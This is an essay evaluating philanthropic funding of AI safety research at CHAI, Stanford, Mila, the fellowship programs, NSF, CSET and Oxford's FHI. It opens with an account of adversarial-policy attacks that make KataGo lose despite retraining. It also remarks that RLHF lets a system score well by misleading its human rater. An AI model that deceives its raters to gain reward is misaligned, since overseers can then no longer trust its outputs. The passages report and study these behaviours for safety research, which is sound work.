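In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network but could not see its weights. It learned to make KataGo pass too early and lose on points, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the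 computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, using about 14 percent of KataGo's computing power. The new attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

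KataGo plays better when it searches further ahead, and researchers measure this search in visits per move. The new attacker won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is well above the best human players. It still won 72 percent of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The attacker was otherwise bad at Go and lost to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

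KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker almost stopped winning, but after further training, that attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The developers added more such positions in 2024, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 56 percent of games against the updated program at 65,536 visits. Training against known attacks made new ones harder to find but did not remove the weakness.

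The experiment is strong evidence that a system can perform far better than people on average and still be unreliable when someone tries to make it fail, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Unlike most of the theory on assistance games, the experiment concerned a widely used program that anyone could test.

### Influence on the training of language models

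Companies generally train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than by solving assistance games. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training then favors the kinds of answer they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind largely developed this method. Laidlaw and colleagues, who work at Berkeley and want assistance games to succeed, call RLHF the dominant paradigm and assistance games "poorly studied."

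Both approaches infer what people want from people's behavior. Russell reported in 2020 that CHAI researchers had shown formally that many settings studied by other safety groups fit within the assistance-game framework. That may help theorists, but it isn't evidence that the other groups got their ideas from CHAI. Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning goes back to 1998, so some of his influence on the field is independent of the center.

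With RLHF, a system can earn a high score by misleading the person who rates it. In an assistance game, its reward depends on the person's actual goal, so misleading the person does not raise the reward. RLHF also usually rewards single answers, which gives a model little incentive to ask what the user meant.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how companies could replace RLHF. Chat messages would be the actions in the game, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would simulate the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of hidden tests, so the assistant would benefit from finding bugs that the user had missed. In 2025 this was a proposal for future work, and it would work only as well as the simulated users and judges did.

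Russell does not think the industry has taken a safe course. Mint (2026) reported that at an event in New Delhi in February 2026, he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and said that adding safety measures afterward would not fix the problem. He said that some companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and that engineers at leading laboratories had privately told him 60 or 70 percent. By comparison, he said, European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year.

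Russell's private figures are hearsay, and he was mistaken in saying that the AI industry was off by a factor of "10 to 50 million," since even certain disaster is only ten million times as likely as a one-in-ten-million event. Another speaker, Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years." But Russell's broader judgment matters because CHAI's declared aim was to reorient AI research toward provably beneficial systems. Ten years after the founding grant, its director believed that the leading companies were still going the wrong way.

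### Students and graduates

Most public information about CHAI's people and publications comes from the center itself. In September 2020, Russell counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, five staff and roughly 25 PhD students. A record six new PhD students had just joined. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) gives the same totals, but in an overview carried over from 2020.

According to Russell, CHAI researchers published 54 papers and six students completed PhDs in the 18 months to the end of 2021. The destinations he lists for the students suggest that only five did. One destination is Oregon State University, which hired Karthika Mohan. She already had a doctorate from UCLA, and CHAI described her as a postdoctoral scholar in a notice about its new alumni.

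*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists four completed PhDs and 32 papers by student researchers for the 12 months to April 2023. Of the graduates, Adam Gleave went to FAR AI, a new safety research organization, and Michael Dennis went to DeepMind. Andrea Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Paria Rashidinejad stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc.

CHAI's *Our People* page listed the positions below in September 2026. Some entries are out of date. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's biography, for example, still describes his July 2021 start at MIT as upcoming.

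| Former PhD student | Years as a student | Listed post |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Safety researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Chief executive, Hortus AI |
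| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Head of community, FAR AI |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Research scientist, Cruise |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Founder, FAR AI |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Research scientist, Meta |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Model safety team, OpenAI |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | Technical staff, OpenAI |

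The alumni page also lists two former students without full dates. Lawrence Chan works at METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, and Daniel Filan manages research at MATS, a training program for safety researchers. At least eight of the 15 work on AI safety, five of them at nonprofits, though the page may leave out people who went into unrelated work.

The dates make it harder to credit the founding grant. Eight of the 13 students in the table started in 2016 or earlier, so Berkeley had almost certainly admitted them before the award in August 2016. The earliest students the grant could have helped recruit started in 2017, and the first of them finished in 2022, six years after the award, as one would expect from the academic calendar. CHAI could report good results sooner mainly because it began with students who were already at Berkeley.

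Those students may still have benefited. Shah had been working on program synthesis, a branch of programming-language research, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that AI safety mattered. Three years later, he accepted a job at DeepMind. CHAI gave him advisers and colleagues to work with on AI safety, though it was not what brought him to Berkeley or, as far as one can tell, what convinced him that the subject was important.

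Sadigh is a weaker case. She was a student in Shankar Sastry's laboratory, and her link to CHAI was a collaboration with Anca Dragan. Russell nevertheless put her at the top of a list of students who had received significant training "from CHAI or CHAI PIs" (principal investigators), and counted 33 of her 44 papers since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals. Her career does show how quickly an academic field can produce new professors. She finished in 2017, and her own student Erdem Bıyık finished at Stanford in 2022, came to CHAI as a postdoc and then became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California.

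Russell offers some evidence that CHAI made the subject more respectable in universities. He wrote in 2020 that Hadfield-Menell was, as far as CHAI knew, the first person hired by a major university after a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI and CHAI's alternative. He reported that more applicants to Berkeley's AI laboratory were naming CHAI in their statements, but gave no numbers. Some of CHAI's professors sit on the admissions committee, so they could have seen this directly.

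### Workshops, books and policy advice

CHAI's annual workshop had 30 participants in 2017, 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, by Russell's count. The last increase came when the workshop moved online because of the pandemic, which made attending quicker and less expensive. A little over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work because of the workshop. But CHAI invited people whom earlier participants had recommended, and it had no comparison group, so some of them would probably have made the same changes anyway.

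Shah's weekly *Alignment Newsletter* reached people who never attended the center's events. By 2020, it had more than 1,700 email subscribers, and he and his team had summarized almost 1,500 papers. In October 2022, the National Science Foundation paid for a CHAI workshop with 51 attendees, the first that a government had funded. This funding is better evidence of academic standing than the center's attendance figures, because an outside body had to decide that the subject deserved public money.

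Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, explained CHAI's approach to general readers. Major newspapers reviewed it, and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, praised it. One of them, Judea Pearl, wrote that it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns." The fourth edition of Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig followed in 2020, with sections on the risks of fixed objectives and much of the technical material from CHAI's papers. Almost 1,500 universities used the textbook, so it may have reached more students than everything else CHAI did. It is unknown whether those sections changed what the students went on to study.

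Russell made the same argument in the BBC's annual Reith Lectures in 2021. He estimated that they reached tens of millions of people worldwide.

CHAI's policy work grew after ChatGPT appeared. In the first half of 2023, Russell met officials at 10 Downing Street and the Foreign Office in London, staff of three American senators, and ministers or officials in several other countries. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, co-wrote a brief to the United States Supreme Court on social media algorithms. The brief argued that a platform's liability should depend on whether the platform contributed to harm, regardless of the type of algorithm. Participants cited the brief in oral arguments.

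Russell's 2023 report also calls his involvement "instrumental" in getting the European Union's AI Act to treat recommender systems, which choose what people see online, as high-risk. The report gives no supporting evidence, and it can describe only a draft because the EU adopted the Act a year later. Meetings and citations are easy to verify, but it is hard to tell what one professor changed in a major law because many people lobby on it.

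### How much of this the grant paid for

CHAI's central idea, the assistance game, predates Open Philanthropy's founding grant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues released their paper on it in June 2016, two months before the award. They thanked CHAI, along with the Future of Life Institute and American military research programs. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, and Laidlaw and colleagues credit both groups with introducing assistance games. Fern's group had treated the human as part of the environment, and the 2016 paper was new in treating her as a player with a reason to teach.

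*The Off-Switch Game* appeared in November 2016, only three months after the award, and lists Open Philanthropy among its supporters. The four researchers who wrote it had already worked together on assistance games. The money may have helped them finish the paper, but they would probably have written it anyway.

Several institutions share credit for the Go experiments. Russell called them "CHAI research," but only five of the 11 researchers listed a Berkeley affiliation, and one of them, Gleave, also belonged to FAR AI. Tony Wang of MIT invented the main algorithm and ran many of the experiments, while Russell gave guidance and feedback. CHAI still contributed substantially. Gleave, who had developed the earlier attack as a CHAI student, managed the project, and a discovery by Dennis, another CHAI student, inspired the work.

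Russell was a tenured professor with other funding, and his textbook was already a standard. He could have written *Human Compatible* and updated the textbook without the center, though he would have had fewer results from his own group to include in them.

The link is much clearer for *AssistanceZero*, because Laidlaw and colleagues state that Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI and a National Science Foundation grant supported the work. The project needed a group that would keep working on assistance games for years while most of the field used other approaches, and few other funders were paying for that. The results appeared in April 2025, more than eight years after the founding grant and near the end of its renewal.

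## Multi-year grants to professors and doctoral students

Besides CHAI, which gathered its researchers around one center, Open Philanthropy funded established professors in their own laboratories from 2017 and paid doctoral students directly from 2018. These grants cost far less than a center, and many recipients were working mainly on other subjects when funded.

### Grants to laboratories

When Open Philanthropy made one of the first such grants, to Percy Liang at Stanford, it said it planned to fund several other leading AI researchers. It wanted to bring younger people into AI safety, make progress on technical problems and establish the subject as a field of research. The table lists six of these grants.

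| Lead researchers | University | Amount | Term | Average per year | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, first grant | Stanford | $1,337,600 | Four years | $334,000 | Robustness, verification, uncertainty |
| Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup | Montréal and McGill | $2,400,000 | Four years | $600,000 | Any safety topic |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley | $1,450,016 | Four years | $363,000 | Robots with wrongly stated objectives |
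| Jacob Steinhardt | UC Berkeley | $1,111,000 | Three years | $370,000 | Robustness, value learning |
| Percy Liang, renewal | Stanford | $1,500,000 | Three years | $500,000 | Safety and alignment |
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Three years | $477,000 | Adversarial robustness |

Together these grants total about $9.2 million, roughly half of what Berkeley received for CHAI. None lasted the five years that a PhD often takes.

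Liang first received $25,000 in March 2017 for time to work on a proposal. The full grant began that July and paid for about three graduate students. Liang planned to spend about 20 percent of his own research time on the project. His topics included defending models against deliberate attacks, building models that detect when their predictions are uncertain, and specifying a machine's goals in ordinary language. Open Philanthropy left his agenda open, although it disagreed with him about which problems were most promising and its two technical advisors disagreed with each other. Daniel Dewey, the program officer, had already changed his mind in favor of one line of research after Liang argued for it.

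Liang thought he could make measurable progress on these topics. He also thought the principles he found were reasonably likely to apply to catastrophic risks, though that would be much harder to evaluate. So the grant would produce papers soon, but the results that mattered most to the funder would take a long time.

Open Philanthropy's staff said they would base the renewal on their advisors' view of the research, Liang's next plans and how well the program had brought students into the field. They thought the most likely reason not to renew would be that Liang found alignment a poor fit. That evidently didn't happen, and Open Philanthropy renewed the grant at a rate about 50 percent higher, in 2021 according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. Liang later led a $2,937,000 project, also funded by Open Philanthropy, to build a test of the cybersecurity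 capabilities of language-model agents. That is slightly more than his two earlier grants combined, and the project is good evidence that he kept working on subjects the funder cared about.

The 2017 grant to Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal, had a different rationale. Open Philanthropy (2017) considered Yoshua Bengio's laboratory one of the best in the world and believed that many of the most talented researchers passed through it before taking other jobs. The institute was already fairly well funded, but Bengio said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him the full amount. Pineau and Precup received $200,000 a year between them. A donor who gives more to a laboratory that already has enough money is mainly paying it to change what it studies, in the hope that students who would have worked on something else will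 try safety research.

Bengio was free to choose his projects, but staff expected to end their support if he spent half or more of the money on research they did not find promising. Open Philanthropy later gave Mila another $2 million over two years for AI safety. Bengio became one of the most prominent scientists to warn about advanced AI, but mainly from 2023, after ChatGPT appeared and about two years after the four-year grant ended. The grant may have helped by exposing him and his students to the subject, but the timing makes it hard to give the grant much credit for his change of view.

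At Berkeley, Levine and Dragan each planned to spend about 20 percent of their time on a project with four graduate students, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017). They intended to study how robots misbehave when people specify the wrong objective. Dragan had co-written CHAI's paper on assistance games the year before, so the grant extended work she had already begun. Levine was not one of CHAI's founding investigators, so his case is a better test of whether a grant can redirect a professor. He remained best known for robot learning and co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence in 2024.

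Steinhardt did not need persuading either, since he had published on AI safety as a student. His December 2019 grant paid for students to work on robustness, value learning and ways of combining different people's preferences, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019). Later, much of his support was for computing. Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* describes a grant of $1,443,540 over three years for a cluster that his laboratory would share with CHAI. The $2,587,634 computing grant, more than twice the size of the 2019 award for students, followed in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025).

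Madry's grant from Open Philanthropy was one of a group of awards for adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop carefully designed inputs from making a model fail. Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington received $730,000 through Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave $330,000 each for Zico Kolter's work at Carnegie Mellon and David Wagner's at Berkeley. All four awards lasted three years.

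Robustness was already a respectable subject in machine learning, so these professors could start at once and publish in the usual journals and conferences. But a model that misreads an altered image may have little in common with a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. CHAI's attacks on KataGo are probably the best evidence that robustness matters for more powerful systems. Two of the professors later took prominent safety roles at OpenAI. Madry led its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models, and Kolter joined its board and chaired the safety committee. Their expertise in robustness presumably helped them get these roles, but they had much of it before the grants.

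It is hard to say which papers these grants funded, because Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a list for any of them and professors usually combine money from several sources to support a student. The more visible result is that some recipients, above all Liang, kept working on safety. Dragan and Steinhardt showed the clearest commitment to safety, but they were already committed before they received the money.

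### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) describes a fellowship that paid students instead of their supervisors. The fellowship offered current and incoming PhD students up to five years of support, with possible renewal. Each year a fellow would receive a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs.

Few fellows received five full years of funding. GradFund, a Rutgers University service that helps graduate students find funding, said in 2019 that the awards lasted through the fifth year of the PhD, so a student who joined in the second year would get about three years. The budgets are consistent with this, since the first four classes cost an average of about $229,000 per fellow, and five years of stipend and research money would come to $250,000 before tuition.

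Open Philanthropy staff looked for fellows with academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. More than 180 people applied for the seven places in the first class, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018). *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) reports four fellows from 397 applicants, or 1 percent, although it lists five names.

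The table lists all five classes. Details of the other three come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019), *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020) and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022). A dagger marks students whose biographies at the time described work on making AI systems safe or making them follow human values, preferences or goals.

| Class | Estimated cost | Applicants | Fellows |
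|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,245,000 | More than 180 | Felix Berkenkamp†, Noam Brown, Ruth Fong, Jon Gauthier, Michael Janner, Chris Maddison, Aditi Raghunathan |
| 2019 | $2,325,000 | More than 175 | Julius Adebayo, Aidan Gomez, Andrew Ilyas, Pratyusha Kalluri, Siddharth Karamcheti†, Lydia T. Liu, Smitha Milli†, Max Simchowitz |
| 2020 | $2,300,000 | More than 380 | Dami Choi, Cody Coleman, Frances Ding, Stanislav Fort, Peter Henderson, Dan Hendrycks†, Leqi Liu†, Clare Lyle, Ethan Perez, Alex Tamkin |
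| 2021 | $1,000,000 | 397 | Collin Burns†, Jared Quincy Davis, Meena Jagadeesan, Jesse Mu, Tan Zhi-Xuan† |
| 2022 | $1,840,000 | Unspecified | Maksym Andriushchenko, Usman Anwar†, Cynthia Chen†, Adam Gleave†, Qian Huang, Erik Jenner†, Zhijing Jin†, Daniel Kunin, Cassidy Laidlaw†, Lauro Langosco†, Johannes Treutlein† |

The five classes cost about $8.7 million for 41 named students. The last class looks cheap partly because the Future of Life Institute, which also funds work on extreme risks from AI, paid half the cost of five fellows, according to Open Philanthropy.

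### How many fellows worked on safety

Fifteen of the 41 fellows (37 percent) were working on safety when they were chosen, according to the rule used to assign the daggers. A looser rule that also counts robustness, reliability and interpretability (explaining how a model works inside) raises the number to 28 (68 percent). Both rules rely on a one-paragraph biography of each fellow, so they can miss people. Perez, for example, has no dagger because he described his aim as building systems that could answer questions people cannot, but he later did safety research at Anthropic.

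Only seven of the 30 students in the first four classes have a dagger, compared with eight of the 11 in the last class. Part of the change may be in vocabulary, since by 2022 more students were using the word "alignment" for this kind of work. But the early classes also included people working on poker, faster training and the theory of optimization. In choosing them, Open Philanthropy was betting that talented people who cared about the long-term effects of AI would move toward safety if they had the freedom to do so. By 2022 it was mostly choosing students who already worked on safety.

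Six years after its founding grant, CHAI had helped train five of the 11 fellows in the class. Gleave was a student there, and Stuart Russell and Dragan supervised Laidlaw. Open Philanthropy also noted that Chen and Langosco had been interns at the center and that Jenner had done research with it.

Judging the program fairly requires knowing where every fellow works now. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published this information, so the share of fellows now in safety research remains unknown. The careers that are easiest to follow are those of the best-known fellows, and a success rate based on them would mostly reflect who became famous. In this group, Hendrycks and Gleave lead safety organizations, while Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Brown went to OpenAI, where he worked on models that reason before they answer.

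Raghunathan's career is the closest to what Open Philanthropy had hoped for. She won a fellowship in 2018, in the second year of her PhD under Liang. She then became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where Open Philanthropy supported her research in August 2021 and later with $343,235 over three years. Within about four years, it had funded her supervisor's laboratory, her studies and the start of her own group.

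Maddison became a supervisor even faster. According to Open Philanthropy, he joined the 2018 class and was co-supervising Choi at the University of Toronto by 2020, when she won a fellowship. But Open Philanthropy noted in 2018 that he was already a research scientist at DeepMind and had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project. His quick progress owed a lot to work he had done before the award. The same was true of CHAI's early graduates.

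### Whether the students needed the money

The main objection to the fellowship is that its fellows would have found funding anyway. Doctoral students in machine learning at leading universities usually live on a supervisor's grant, a teaching job or another fellowship. When Open Philanthropy announced the awards, 35 of the 41 fellows had already started their PhDs. Lyle was studying at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, and Lydia Liu had a Microsoft fellowship. Bergal invited applications from people who already had funding but liked the program's mission and community.

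The severe competition strengthens the objection, because someone who can beat a hundred other applicants for a fellowship is also likely to win other awards and to have professors willing to fund them. Most of the 41 would probably have finished a PhD without Open Philanthropy.

The program's defenders can accept this and still argue that the grants gave students more freedom to choose their topics. Students who depend on a professor's grant generally have to work on its subject, but an independent stipend lets them change subject without asking anyone to pay for it. Open Philanthropy gave fellows a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable. It also wanted them to form a community, and planned to bring them together once or twice a year. Those meetings could have mattered more than the stipend to a student with no one else in their department interested in AI risk.

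That reply is more convincing for some fellows than for others. At least seven had a supervisor whom Open Philanthropy was already funding or had funded to work on safety. Liang supervised Raghunathan and Huang, Dragan supervised Milli and Laidlaw, and Steinhardt supervised Hendrycks, Ding and Jagadeesan. These students probably already had considerable freedom to study safety. Their fellowships may have helped other students instead, because a professor who no longer has to pay one student can afford to take on another.

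This freedom also allowed a fellow to carry on exactly as before. The Future of Life Institute has a stricter rule for its own PhD fellowship. It says students already in a doctoral program qualify only if they would otherwise lack funding to work on existential safety, although it still has to trust what applicants say about their alternatives.

Open Philanthropy could have tested its program by tracking the applicants who narrowly missed out. If 60 percent of fellows and 30 percent of runners-up were doing safety research five years later, the fellowship would probably deserve some credit, while equal figures would mean the objection was largely right. Each class was too small to test separately, but all five together would have allowed a rough comparison. Without that comparison, the evidence suggests that the students would have finished their degrees anyway, but it doesn't show whether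 they would have chosen the same subjects.

### How the program ended

Open Philanthropy lists no class after the one it announced in April 2022 and does not appear to have explained why. The known application deadlines fell in late October, so the next call would normally have gone out in autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released at the end of November. If staff had already decided not to issue that call, the burst of concern that followed ChatGPT cannot have been the reason.

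Open Philanthropy had ample money for the field. In the same month as the last fellowship class, its staff recommended $14,459,002 for specific alignment projects, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). That was almost eight times the cost of the 2022 fellows. Staff may have come to prefer choosing projects to choosing people, but two awards are not enough to establish this.

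The Future of Life Institute continued its similar fellowship for longer. Applications for the most recent round were due in November 2025, but the institute is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the program's direction.

### Reaching more faculty through the National Science Foundation

Open Philanthropy's staff could get to know only a limited number of professors, so in 2023 they tried to reach others through the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government agency that funds much of the country's academic computer science. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) announced a joint program with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, with a planned budget of $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the total.

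Researchers could apply for grants of up to $800,000 lasting up to three years, or up to $1.5 million lasting up to four. The larger projects had to include experiments on a real system. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. If it made the maximum number of awards of each type, all at the maximum size, a round would cost $10 million.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million, slightly more than planned, to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. The projects involved 15 institutions, including the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta University's research institute and the University of South Carolina, as well as Harvard and Princeton. Berkeley took part in two projects, but Stanford and MIT, where Open Philanthropy had funded Liang and Madry, were not among the recipients. A private funder with a small staff would have found it difficult to reach this range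 of institutions.

The projects also differed in subject from Open Philanthropy's own grants. Most concerned robots, self-driving cars, power systems or other machines that act in the physical world. Only the projects at Harvard and at UCLA with the University of Illinois were mainly about generative AI. The call for proposals did mention systems that competently pursue unintended objectives, which is close to CHAI's central concern, and it invited work on the internal logic of trained models. But NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. That ruled out projects focused on attacks, like much of the adversarial robustness work that Open Philanthropy had funded elsewhere.

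Open Philanthropy gave up most of its control in return for this reach. NSF managed the reviews and chose the winners, while the private partners could only observe the process and read the reviews and later reports. For the grants to Liang and Bengio, by contrast, Open Philanthropy's staff had argued about the research agenda from the start and kept the right to stop funding.

How much the $5 million added depends on what NSF would have done alone. If the private money persuaded the agency to create the program, each dollar from Open Philanthropy brought three more for safety research. If NSF would have spent $15 million on the subject anyway, the contribution added only $5 million. The actual effect was probably somewhere in between, because a government agency has its own reasons to care about safe cars and power grids.

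The program might also influence academics who never received an award. Professors pay attention to what NSF funds, and they can see from an official call for proposals that safety is a legitimate subject for a grant application. NSF also required the winners to meet every year and encouraged their students and postdocs to attend. The longest projects from the first round could run until about 2027, so most of the students who worked on them will start their careers after that.

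## University centers at Georgetown and Oxford

Open Philanthropy's largest university grants went to policy research. It gave about $102 million in three grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. That is more than twice what CHAI, the six laboratory projects and the doctoral fellows received in total. Open Philanthropy also became the main funder of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, with a large part of the institute's biggest grant unspent. CSET was still operating in 2026.

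### Why Open Philanthropy put a policy center in a university

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, about ten times the founding grant to CHAI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its staff expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, and thought the resulting funding decisions and regulations could do a lot of good or harm, depending on how well officials understood the technology. The staff also thought that people in national security often cared too much about technological superiority. A country can lead in AI and still suffer an accident with its own systems, or enter an arms race that makes everyone less safe.

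As with CHAI, much of the case for funding rested on one person, Jason Matheny, who had directed IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy's staff thought no one else combined government experience, knowledge of AI and close attention to its risks.

Open Philanthropy said less about why CSET should belong to a university. Georgetown University partly explained this when it announced the grant, saying that CSET would join its School of Foreign Service and draw on the university's extensive networks in security policy. Georgetown also had students and faculty, and one of CSET's goals was to prepare them and its own staff for policy jobs. A university's name may have reassured officials who were wary of a new organization with one large donor, though Open Philanthropy did not give this as a reason.

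Open Philanthropy attributed the grant's size partly to "the long commitment necessary to get a new center started." It warned that the grant could fail if CSET's advice came too early to be useful, or if the center drew attention to AI and provoked harmful regulation. The staff would also need to reconsider their support if Matheny left.

Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, a little over two years into the grant. Open Philanthropy had added $8 million that January, and in August it recommended another $38,920,000 over three years. Its staff had evidently decided that CSET could manage without its founder. Dewey Murdick, who had run CSET's data science work, became director, and CSET announced that its funding for 2019 to 2025 would exceed $100 million.

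### Reports and government posts

By the time of that announcement, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. *Reports* describes the center's main subjects as the talent, data and computing power behind AI, and the use of AI in cybersecurity and national security. CSET also publishes translations and expert testimony. Its 2025 annual report highlights work on AI agents, China's fusion of military and civilian technology, and AI systems that help build other AI systems.

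CSET said in 2021 that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had cited its research in reports. The citations show that officials found the work useful, but not that it changed their decisions.

The movement of CSET staff into government is easier to trace. By 2021, former employees had taken jobs at the National Security Council, the White House science office and in Congress. Matheny held several senior White House posts until June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Semafor later called Buchanan one of the main architects of the Biden administration's effort to limit exports of advanced chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Two other former CSET employees took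 senior roles at the Horizon Institute, which one of them co-founded and which places AI policy fellows in government offices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

CSET's grant term was long, but its first results came quickly. Within about two years it was publishing reports and sending people into government, while a doctoral student recruited in 2019 would have been less than halfway through a five-year PhD. Better government decisions about advanced AI, Open Philanthropy's ultimate goal, may take much longer and will be harder to trace to the center.

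### Criticism of a single donor's influence

CSET's success in placing people in government also drew criticism. In October 2023, Fortune (2023) summarized a Politico investigation into Open Philanthropy, which was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that this network would shift policymakers' attention to the long-term risks of AI and away from other problems.

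The Washington Examiner made a more specific charge about CSET in April 2026. It had obtained documents showing that Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. At the time, Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded those grants, had also been a major investor in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic in early 2021. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls that Buchanan had worked on.

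Senator Ted Cruz had raised the same concern in letters to federal agencies in 2024, naming Moskovitz. He argued that fellows hired under the law might be shaping policy to benefit "their organizations' funders and not the American people." Buchanan replied that he had complied with every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

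Open Philanthropy made CSET's founding grant two years before Anthropic's first funding round, so the dates don't support the idea that it founded CSET to help Anthropic. By the time it renewed the grant, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. That created a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

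A milder version of the criticism is harder to answer. As the Washington Examiner acknowledges, donors often support people who already agree with them, so the preferences of the wealthy can gain weight in policy debates even when donors give no instructions. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant fits this description, since its staff favored Matheny partly because he worried about the same risks as they did and broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible.

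CSET does not appear to have replied to these articles in detail, but its *Funding Policy* states that questions from policymakers and the judgment of its own researchers determine what it studies. CSET does not lobby, and employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work. Murdick argued in 2021 that the grant made researchers freer because they could choose important topics without owing anyone short-term project results. CSET's rules can stop an employee from favoring a company in which they own shares, but they do little about a center's dependence on one donor for most of its budget.

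That dependence has probably lessened. The Hewlett Foundation became an early second donor in November 2019, when it granted $2 million over two years for the cybersecurity program, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*. In September 2026, CSET's list of donors also included Google.org, the Musk Foundation, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. Open Philanthropy, still listed under its old name, was the only donor at $10 million or more.

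CSET's donor list gives ranges instead of exact amounts and doesn't specify which years they cover. If the list covers CSET's whole history, the other donors gave between about $8 million and $66 million in total. Open Philanthropy's share would then be at least 60 percent and could be above 90 percent. The list doesn't show who funds CSET now that the period covered by the 2021 agreement has ended.

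### How the Future of Humanity Institute grew

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur who had made a very large donation to the university. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but also hired mathematicians, computer scientists and others. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that FHI at first had only three paid researchers besides its director. It took on some less relevant work to pay its bills, and later accepted £900,000 from the insurer Amlin for a project on risk models.

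Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, wrote that it looked for neglected subjects, showed that progress on them was possible, and then let others take over. AI became a major focus after 2010. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned about AI systems far more capable than people, and much more money followed.

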